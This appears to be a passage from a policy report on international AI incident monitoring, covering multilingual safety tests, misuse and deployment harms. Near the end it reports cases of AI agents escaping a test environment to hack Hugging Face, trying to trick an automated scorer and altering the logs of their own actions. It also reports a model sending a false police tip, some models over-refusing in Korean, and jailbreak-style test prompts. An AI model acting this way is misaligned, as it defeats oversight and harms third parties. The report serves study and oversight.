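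They don't rely on raw percentages. Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, set out the method that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish body in charge of VigiBase, uses. It compares the number of reports that link a drug to a reaction with the number one would expect if the two were unrelated:

expected reports = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) ÷ all reports

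The Centre then calculates an *Information Component* (IC) from the observed number O and the expected number E:

IC = log₂[(O + ½) ÷ (E + ½)]

An IC of zero means as many reports as expected, and an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many. The added halves prevent an overreaction to very small numbers. One report where 0.1 were expected is ten times the expected number, but the halves reduce that ratio to 2.5. Analysts also calculate a range of plausible values for the IC and usually look for pairs where the whole range is above zero.

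The calculation can be done without knowing how many people take the drug. It also works when doctors report only a small share of reactions, provided that share is similar across drugs and reactions. This makes it attractive for AI, where we mostly don't know how many people are exposed to a system or how likely they are to report a problem.

To apply it to the chatbot, suppose that in both A and B, 0.6% of reports about all AI systems mention the failure.

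| | Reports about the chatbot | Expected failures | Observed failures | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 9,900 | 59.4 | 50 | −0.2 |
| Region B | 100 | 0.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Both together | 10,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The pooled data show nothing unusual, but B has a very strong signal. Analysing groups separately has picked up real cases like this. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* describes a link between an antibiotic combination and inflammation around the brain that stood out among men but not in VigiBase as a whole. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research project, got better results from analysing age groups and countries of origin separately than from stratification, which combines the groups into one adjusted figure.

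### What VigiBase shows about uneven reporting

More than 160 countries send reports to VigiBase, but in very unequal numbers. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, 43.7% came from the Americas and 1.6% from the WHO's African region. Dhakal (2025), in *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, grouped countries by an index of income, health and education, adjusted for inequality. From 2010 to 2022, the most developed group supplied about 78% of reports and the least developed about 4%. Income alone accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in reporting rates between countries.

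Dhakal found that reports from the least developed group of countries were more complete than those from the most developed group. In the least developed group, 44% of reports fell below the threshold for a well-documented case, compared with 82% in the most developed. Doctors and pharmacists wrote two-thirds of the reports from the least developed group, while patients and other consumers wrote nearly half of those from the most developed. Perhaps only the clearest cases are reported where reporting is difficult. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that new participants would add only noise.

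The missing reports also differ in subject from the ones the network receives. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* points out that low-income countries send relatively more reports about drugs against infections, so harms from those drugs are less visible in the global total. More reports from a high-income country such as Sweden would not fill that gap.

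National databases can also produce different warnings. *Cross national pharmacovigilance analysis of drug-induced delirium* compared reports of delirium in the United States, Japan and Canada. Five drugs, including the sleeping pill zolpidem, gave signals in at least two countries, but epilepsy drugs as a class did so only in the United States. The strongest Japanese signals included the antiviral valaciclovir, while the strongest American ones included the muscle relaxant baclofen. This doesn't prove that the drugs affect Japanese and American patients differently, because people aged 75 or over account for 42% of the reports in the Japanese database with a known age, and doctors in the two countries may prescribe different drugs to that age group.

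Investigators have to rule out such explanations one by one, and they end up dismissing most regional signals. Sandberg and colleagues searched 15.4 million reports for reactions that stood out in a particular group of patients but not in the whole database. Specialists reviewed 354 of the resulting signals and published seven. According to the paper's tables, 120 of the 354 concerned a country or region, and only one of these led to a published warning, which was about palpitations among Asian patients who took the diabetes drug glibenclamide. Gene variants common in Asian populations may slow the drug's breakdown.

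One in 120 is a low rate, though it probably understates what local data can offer. The system that ranked signals for review gave full marks only to signals with reports from at least seven countries, so a harm confined to one country started at a disadvantage. An AI network that used the same rule to reduce false alarms would tend to discard the signals that a new participant had brought in.

Someone also has to look for the local pattern. Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025) found in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* that many poorer countries now collect reports of side effects but leave a considerable share unanalysed. If nobody in B examines B's reports separately and the network's analysts look only at the total, B's pattern will stay diluted however many reports B sends.

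### False alarms

Each additional region increases the number of false signals a network should expect by chance. A network that checks 50 kinds of failure in each of 100 countries makes 5,000 comparisons. Even if nothing were wrong anywhere, about 125 of them would look suspiciously high at the usual 95% level, and two or three would at 99.9%. Sandberg and colleagues used stricter levels for their subgroups for this reason. With stricter levels, however, a problem in a small country goes unnoticed unless it is very large or there are many reports from that country.

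Chance may be a smaller problem than bias. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre tested its method on data from which it had removed every real association between drugs and reactions. False signals were generally rare, and no more common in countries with few reports. But the test left out 21 countries with too little data, all with fewer than 500 reports, and it could not cover bias, which has more varied causes. Among the signals that Sandberg and colleagues' reviewers rejected, one probably arose because a country was monitoring the drug closely, and another because patients in the group were also taking a second drug known to cause the reaction. A newspaper campaign against one chatbot could easily create a similar false signal in AI reports.

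A false alarm can use up years of work. Early analyses linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to ALS. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* recounts that the US drug regulator investigated and others carried out population studies, which found no increased risk. By Panajotovikj and Mestres's measure, VigiBase contains 1.2 million suspicious drug-reaction pairs, far too many to investigate them all. They suggest that duplicate reports and differences between national reporting practices may weaken individual associations in VigiBase, which is larger than the main American database but yields fewer signals.

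AI databases are far below this scale. If Africa's 1.3% share of AIM's incidents holds for all of the database's roughly 18,900 entries, the whole continent has about 250. The countries left out of the Uppsala test also had fewer than 500 reports each. For now, reading the African entries closely is likely to reveal more than a statistical screen would.

### The case for concentrating on frontier developers

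The sums so far count every threat equally, which is questionable because one stolen model, or one agent that escapes its developer's control, could do more damage than thousands of bad medical answers. The first evidence of such a threat will probably be in the test results and security logs of the *frontier developers*, the few companies that build the most advanced models. Observers reading newspapers around the world would never see it there. People who can test these models properly are scarce, and their time is better spent inside a laboratory than on sorting doubtful reports from fifty countries. Reporting laws in California and New York follow a similar logic. Mengesha and colleagues note that these laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

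Incident counts support this view only weakly. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. But they warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so part of this concentration comes from press attention. A better argument for this view is the severity of incidents, which counts do not measure.

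The detection formula can account for severity by using shares of expected damage instead of shares of events. Suppose that 95% of the expected damage comes from dangers inside frontier laboratories and 5% from region B. Ten outside observers each notice 5% of what goes wrong in the laboratories, so together they catch about 40% of it. Adding a tester with inside access who notices 60% would raise this to 76% and the network's total by 34 percentage points. An observer in B who noticed everything there would add at most five points. On these invented but not absurd figures, the first new post should clearly go to the laboratory tester.

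Concentration makes most sense for dangers that exist before release and do not depend on where people use the model. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or tries to get round its developer's controls, a skilled team with full access to one copy has a good chance of finding out. Theft of a model also leaves its first traces on the developer's systems. For these threats, widening the membership does little to improve detection unless the new members bring skilled testers or host a frontier developer.

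The argument is much weaker where the danger depends on how people use a system. A laboratory can't monitor a downloaded model that someone runs on their own computer. It also has no record of whether a bank in another country relies on a faulty credit score, or whether a scam works because it imitates a local official. Some state-run influence campaigns, as the previous section described, left no signal in any developer's systems. Local journalists, regulators and victims might find these harms, but more inspectors in California would not.

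Some failures need both kinds of observer. If a safeguard works in English but fails in Luo, the flaw is in the model, and the developer is the one who can repair it. The developer's testers could have found it first, but only if they had thought to test in Luo. With a few well-documented cases from Kenya, they would know where to look long before there were enough cases for a statistical signal.

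Extra posts inside laboratories also bring diminishing returns. In the example with 95% of the damage in the laboratories, a second inside tester adds about 14 points, a third adds five and a fourth adds two. An observer who notices half of B's threats adds 2.5, which is more than the fourth tester. The observer would become the better addition sooner if the inside testers all used the same methods or saw only what the company chose to show them.

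## Threats that are easier to see from some countries than from others

An observer in region B improves detection only if something happens there that people elsewhere can't see. With AI, this might happen for three main reasons. A model may behave worse in the local language. Local groups may misuse it in ways that only people nearby hear about. Or a system may do damage because of how local banks, ministries and clinics use it, even though it causes little trouble abroad. Researchers have measured the language effect far more than the other two, and the results are less clear-cut than one might expect.

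### Language and culture

NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, has run two joint exercises, one on conversation and one on agents, to compare how safe models are across languages.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation exercise, which UK AISI dates to February 2025. Singapore's institute led it and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The members started from about 700 English prompts. Some were harmless, while others asked for help with violent or other crimes, privacy breaches or intellectual property infringement, or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. The members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, often by machine with a native speaker checking the result. For some languages, they translated only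 part of the set. They picked languages that their own staff could speak. Canada's institute, for example, handled Farsi and Cantonese.

Singapore collected the answers and had a third AI model grade them. People from the institutes then graded the same answers, and their grades counted where the two sets of grades differed.

Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. Japanese and Mandarin lagged behind English, as did Swahili, so the gap isn't confined to low-resource languages. The models did worst on attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. English wasn't the safest language on privacy, where its answers scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

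The annotators' comments show differences between answers that such percentages can hide. Asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model told the English-speaking user to keep away and inform the authorities, but told the Farsi-speaking user to talk to the neighbour. The automated judge rated both answers acceptable.

It made other mistakes of this kind, most often passing answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. It missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start, but Farsi answers tended to explain first and decline later. It also rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, whose hero had a Western name. The human graders weren't fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with each other in several cases, and one person did all the grading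 in Farsi.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise, which dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Agents had simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and faced tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The members took most tasks from public test sets, but Kenya's team wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

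| | Conversation exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model, one smaller open one |
| Languages | English and nine others | English and eight others |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to about 700 | 156 |
| Average share that people judged safe | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between people and automated judges | Up to 18.9% (Japanese) | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

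The agents' scores are low partly because an agent could fail a harmless task through incompetence. Overall scores were slightly better in English, but only for one of the two agents, and the other languages had no consistent ranking. With 156 tasks and a single run, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The automated judges showed a clearer pattern. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin. A network that relies on automated grading will therefore tend to get its least reliable results in languages where it also has the fewest staff.

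In a separate exercise run by Singapore, 54 experts from nine Asian countries first listed the stereotypes that mattered most at home, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance. The participants then used four models as ordinary users would, and in half a day they collected 1,335 answers that trained annotators accepted as biased. Of these, 86% took only one prompt. Models gave biased answers even to friendly-sounding questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. About 300 people in seven countries later joined an online round.

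Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the biased answers. This figure doesn't show how often those prompts succeeded, and IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced it. The list of stereotypes is more useful to a monitoring network, because a team that only translated a standard American bias test into Hindi would probably not have asked about caste.

In a second round in January 2026, more than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to make AI apps reveal confidential information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) concludes that apps in regional languages were more vulnerable on most measures, but its figures are mixed. Two of the four kinds of attempt succeeded clearly more often in regional languages than in English (59% against 48%, and 53% against 22%), one succeeded about equally often, and one succeeded less often (26% against 38%). The Vietnamese team also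 took an approach that had worked in Vietnamese and tried it on apps in other languages, but the results were not comparable, so testing in one regional language may reveal little about others.

### Have newer models closed the language gap?

Newer models have not consistently closed the gap, and in some cases it is reversed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and South Korea's institute, compared models' answers in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. When the tasks had no ties to a particular country, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean. This was partly because the test's designers had refined many prompts against American models in English. With short, plainly worded requests, closed models still complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, but the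 five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. Some models were also overcautious in Korean, refusing up to twice as many harmless requests as in English.

Some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations of 16 models. English had the highest failure rate in 22 configurations, but 16 of those were versions of Grok, and OpenAI's models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. Both NAAIMES exercises relied on one run per language for their main results, so they could easily have missed occasional failures.

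Some small models that people can run themselves still show a clear safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An earlier team measured a larger gap on GPT-4 in late 2023, but the two models are too different for the comparison to show a trend. The test also could not separate real safety failures from errors in translation or grading. *Safety filters*, separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, have a similar weakness. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, found that filters from every model family tested scored best in English.

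Iradukunda cites greater danger in low-resource languages as one reason to monitor AI in Africa. The danger clearly differs between models, and a model's average can hide a serious failure in one language or on one subject. The argument is stronger for open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which developers cannot monitor once people download them. None of these measurements covers the models the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

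### Local misuse

On 10 July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, Antonia Juelich's field study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria, uses AI. Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the country's northeast, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees described both main factions using widely available chatbots in military operations as well as for propaganda.

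This contradicted what most analysts had believed. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and not very sophisticated. Juelich could correct that view because former fighters were willing to talk. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an article carried by MCAC, a security analysis centre in Maryland, Juelich attributes their willingness to almost a decade of work on the case and a great deal of trust building.

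A laboratory probably could not have gathered the same evidence. A developer may have records of the conversations, but a question about explosives could come from a fighter, a student or a novelist. Former members could explain who was asking, why, and what the group did with the answers.

The evidence mattered outside Nigeria because the products involved (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) are available almost everywhere. Iradukunda argues that terrorists in other regions are likely to exploit the same weaknesses, especially since Boko Haram has ties to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, whose branches have long shared knowledge and resources. The findings also give developers and governments a baseline for tracking later use. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported general replies from the companies. OpenAI said such use breaks its rules and that it keeps strengthening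 its safeguards, and Google and Anthropic said they design their models to reject dangerous requests.

The evidence arrived about two years late. According to ADF Magazine, a security magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. AIM added its entry, the OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), on 11 July, a day after the press covered the study. Better software for scanning the news could therefore hardly have saved any time. The delay came from the difficulty of finding people who knew what the groups were doing and would talk about it.

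The study's sample of 27 former members cannot show how common AI use was among fighters, and their memories cannot establish how much difference it made to any attack. Developers have since replaced most of the models that fighters could have used in 2024. AIM's entry is less cautious than the study and states as fact that AI directly improved the group's capabilities.

For this kind of threat, the case supports funding people with local ties at least as much as it supports giving more countries seats in a network. Nigeria has no seat in NAAIMES, and the study came out of a British university. The study depended on Juelich's long access to people in northeast Nigeria. A new government member in Abuja might not have had similar access, so the case doesn't prove that more countries need seats.

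### Deployment

A system can also cause harm without a hostile user or any weakness in its safeguards. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates *model risks* from *deployment risks*. Model risks come from a model's capabilities, such as deceiving people, helping with a biological weapon or acting outside human control. Deployment risks arise once an institution uses a system on people, and include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on a committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country because conditions there are different.

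One of Orembo's examples is a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers. A market trader who deals in cash leaves few records, so software that works reasonably well for people with payslips may turn the trader down. Another is a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, where the lack of choice would be harmful even if the software worked perfectly. Orembo also describes medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested, and cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

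The usual remedies may also work poorly in some countries. A transparency report is useful where courts, data protection authorities and journalists can act on it. Orembo argues that safety frameworks tend to assume such institutions exist, along with reliable electricity and formal jobs.

If NAAIMES admitted five more African governments but continued to define safety by what frontier models can do, it might well detect the translation failure, because a laboratory can turn medical phrases into a test and the members already test in Swahili. It would probably miss the credit-scoring case. Lenders often use small specialised models that no frontier test covers, and finding out whom the system rejects would require the lender's data. It would almost certainly miss the identity programme, since no test of a model can show whether a citizen was free to refuse.

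Kenya's membership offers a little evidence on this question. Its team supplied fraud tasks and expertise in Swahili. The joint exercises covered scams, privacy and ordinary crime as well as more exotic dangers, so Orembo's description of an agenda fixed on frontier capabilities is somewhat overstated for this network. Yet neither exercise examined a lender, a welfare office or an identity system. Orembo adds that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Kenya is only one of ten members, but its case suggests that new members may bring new languages and scenarios to the same kind of test without changing what the network counts as a safety problem.

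A broader definition isn't enough by itself either, because somebody has to notice the rejected traders before any definition can apply to them. AIID and AIM already accept many deployment harms, and African countries still account for only a small share of their incidents.

Broadening the definition could also blur a network's focus. Biological weapons, loan decisions and welfare appeals call for different experts, different data and different authorities to act on the findings. A small network that took on all of them might do none well. AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul summarises advice from France's institute that evaluators short of time, access or expertise should first ask which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. By this standard, NAAIMES has little reason to study loan refusals in Nairobi unless a Kenyan regulator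 would use the results. But the standard does not always favour work on frontier dangers. If Kenya's health ministry is choosing a translation tool, a test in Luo is more useful to it than another test on biological weapons.

There is little direct evidence that breadth has harmed any of these networks. The closest comes from the agent exercise, where adding eight languages meant translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Mismatches between the translated tasks and tools sometimes made the tools fail, and Seah and colleagues say that uneven translation quality made the safety results less reliable. This shows that adding languages takes work and reduces precision, but not what happens when a network studies more kinds of harm.

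As a partial solution, Singapore's institute has suggested testing whole systems in realistic settings instead of models alone. Such tests would catch a translation model that fails inside a clinic's app, but not a welfare office that ignores appeals. It seems reasonable for NAAIMES to stay with testing and leave such cases to regulators, researchers and bodies like the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. But Orembo's cases arise where regulators often have the least money and power, so nobody else may be monitoring the harms that NAAIMES leaves out.

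### Could translation and central testing replace local participants?

One well-equipped laboratory could translate its tests into many languages for far less than it would cost a network to recruit dozens of members. This already works for running the tests. Singapore ran the conversation exercise in all ten languages, and Canadian staff covered languages whose main countries have no seat in the network.

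Some research also suggests that even literal translations of prompts can expose much of the safety gap between languages. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that were unexpectedly difficult for models in a particular language, and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although severe mistranslations caused some of the extreme cases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of literal translations and culturally adapted versions were very similar within the same language, but that both were only weakly linked to what the model had learned about safety in English. The evidence is correlational.

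Claims that a language has been tested still need checking. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about 20 multilingual resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that their claims of coverage often did not hold for individual languages. The data needed to detect the remaining failures were also the least likely to exist.

Adapting prompts to local context can raise or lower harm scores. When Lee and colleagues replaced American places and institutions in their prompts with Korean ones, the harm score fell by about 4 percentage points on average, so a test that only translated the prompts would have overstated the danger. They note that the results for Korean were the opposite on another benchmark, which used different kinds of prompts. A central laboratory that only translates its prompts therefore can't know beforehand whether it will overstate or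 understate the danger.

Grading is harder to centralise than testing. Lee and colleagues chose groups of three AI judges by how well they matched human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The group that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on those but only 0.75 on versions adapted to Korean language and context. Native speakers can correct such errors, even if they live in another country. But speaking the language isn't always enough. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

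Central testing also can't establish who is misusing a model. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and got usable information 32% of the time. Interviews couldn't compare so many models so systematically, but the test shows only what the models would provide, not which groups are asking or what they do with the answers. The requests also drew on real cases of terrorist use, which someone had to discover first.

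## What companies, governments, researchers and affected people each see

As in the Boko Haram case, no single group usually holds all the evidence of an AI harm, even within one country.

The table shows what each group can typically observe. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank or a hospital.

| Group | Can observe | Usually cannot observe | Reasons to stay silent |
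|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Conversations and agent logs on their own systems, unreleased models | What people do with an answer, downloaded models running elsewhere | Lawsuits, bad publicity, rivals |
| Deployers | Effects on their own customers, complaints, local conditions | How the developer trained and tested the model, whether other deployers have the same problem | Liability to customers, contracts with the supplier |
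| Governments | Reports that the law requires, secret intelligence, some models before release | Most company logs, events below the legal thresholds | Secrecy, embarrassment over their own systems, dependence on companies for access |
| Independent evaluators | How a model behaves in tests, and internal records if a company shares them | Everyday use, anything outside the agreed scope | Lawsuits, account bans, fear of losing access |
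| Security firms | Attacks on their clients | Who is running an attacking agent and why, harms without a break-in | Client confidentiality, the commercial value of what they know |
| Journalists | Victims' accounts, court files, leaks | Logs, harms that nobody complains about | Libel law, protection of sources |
| Civil society groups | Patterns among the people they help, often in local languages | The technical cause, how many people use the system | Clients' privacy, pressure from funders or the state |
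| Affected people | What happened to them and what it cost | Whether AI played a part, whether it happened to others | Shame, expense, not knowing whom to tell |

Testing before release can't replace the people in the lower half of the table, because many risks may become apparent only in use, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

Outside researchers who find a problem may keep it to themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing their models, and those who probe anyway risk a lawsuit or a banned account. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that researchers also lack a shared system for passing on what they find. If one trick defeats the safeguards of five companies' models, the finder has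 to file five reports. MIT AI Risk's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the result as a disjointed reporting culture in which many such tricks end up on social media.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment.

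Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had informed the police. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them or who was running it. The commercial models it first used to analyse the log blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a downloadable model on its own computers.

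OpenAI had the missing information without realising it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's internal tools raised an alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably involved and told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July.

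Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore gone public four days before OpenAI knew of its own role. The announcement probably also helped OpenAI connect a puzzling internal alert with a break-in elsewhere. If the victim had been a small clinic without a security team, it might have noticed nothing, and OpenAI would have had to work out for itself that there was a victim.

There were earlier signs. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI's models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and had apparently begun probing the site by 13 May, almost two months before the break-in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers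 told Reuters that the activity went beyond OpenAI's description (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, also linked OpenAI's agents to malicious activity at RubyGems, a software repository. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff had not realised this until the group found it.

Outsiders found things that the company had missed despite having the internal logs. One reason may be the amount of data. OpenAI's later review of its agents' past behaviour covered 50 petabytes, and AI picked out material for people to examine.

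Outsiders also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, then examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

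### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* covered the case in October 2026. The police received the tip, which was marked as spam, but had little reason to suspect that an AI company's model had sent it. Anthropic could trace the model's actions but took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". The company published a general account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October.

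An Anthropic model also filled in other government forms. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a State Department official said Anthropic had told the department that a test model submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's public report did not name the systems involved, so readers could not have checked its account with the agencies.

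Australia waited longer for a warning after an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government health statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. In all these government cases the developer gave the warning, and there is no sign that the agency had already worked out what had happened. Hugging Face did much better because it had good monitoring and the attack was serious enough to investigate. Most organisations that an agent might contact have neither the staff nor a reason to look for this kind of activity.

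Singapore and other countries have asked the big AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI has promised Singapore that it will alert affected organisations once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but has not set a deadline. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know straight away.

Existing law gives governments little help here. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined three American state laws that define a reportable incident identically. Only California's was in force in July. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if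 the event also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had altered records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception, but it is still debatable whether the event met the catastrophe condition.

The American government's position is unclear. According to UA.News, a White House task force has called reporting a national security duty but has not specified how it will check compliance or what penalties will apply. Yet the federal guidance of 16 October on handling such incidents only asks companies to share incidents and near misses voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

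### Liability and the missing company records

Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, expected companies and governments to build their own incident collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened in eight years and, in the case of companies, attributes it to how American courts work.

To win damages for an injury, a claimant has to prove that harm occurred. An incident record documents a harm, and a good one also explains the cause. Claimants' lawyers can ask a court to make the company hand over such records, a process called *discovery*. A more honest and detailed record is more useful to both engineers and claimants, so the companies that understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down.

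The legal danger became less theoretical in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor expects the same reasoning to be applied to AI products. Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model errors, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but they don't call them "harms" or "incidents". A network that asks companies only for "incidents" may get very little even where the information exists.

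The Frontier Model Forum also treats liability as an obstacle, but the cases from the summer suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI did not report the Hugging Face intrusion before 19 July because it did not know about it. Once it knew, it went public within two days, though by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and called the police. In the Australian case, where the victim apparently knew nothing, OpenAI did not disclose the incident until the month after discovering it. That delay fits McGregor's account, but slow analysis of a huge archive would also produce it.

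#### Lawyers as translators

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the lawyers review the case and tell the engineers that the chatbot must check a patient's age before it discusses doses of that drug. This improves the product without circulating a long document about the injured patient through the company.

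This might well make that product safer, but it does little for a network, because other developers with the same fault learn nothing and regulators can't count the cases. The arrangement may also make it harder for the patient to prove what went wrong. Court cases are one of the few ways outsiders can see company records, so protecting those records removes one source of evidence even as it creates another. The protection is limited, since American courts generally shield confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts.

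Companies could share the engineering requirement without sharing the case that led to it. Other developers could then check for the same weakness, but they would not know how often it had caused harm or to whom. McGregor says the design problem is still unsolved and is working on it with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit.

#### Security incidents first

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI *security* incidents and label them as such. Governments already coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. A public register of harms that could increase powerful companies' liabilities would face much more resistance. Once an agency has staff and working procedures for security incidents, it could use them for other harms. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the whole range of incidents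 and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

How weak this plan is depends on what counts as security. The model sent its false tip through a form on the Philadelphia police website that was open to everyone. It didn't break into the site, so a definition based on attacks against computer systems would probably leave the case out. The federal guidance of October 2026 addresses this with a new category, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, so the false tip would probably qualify.

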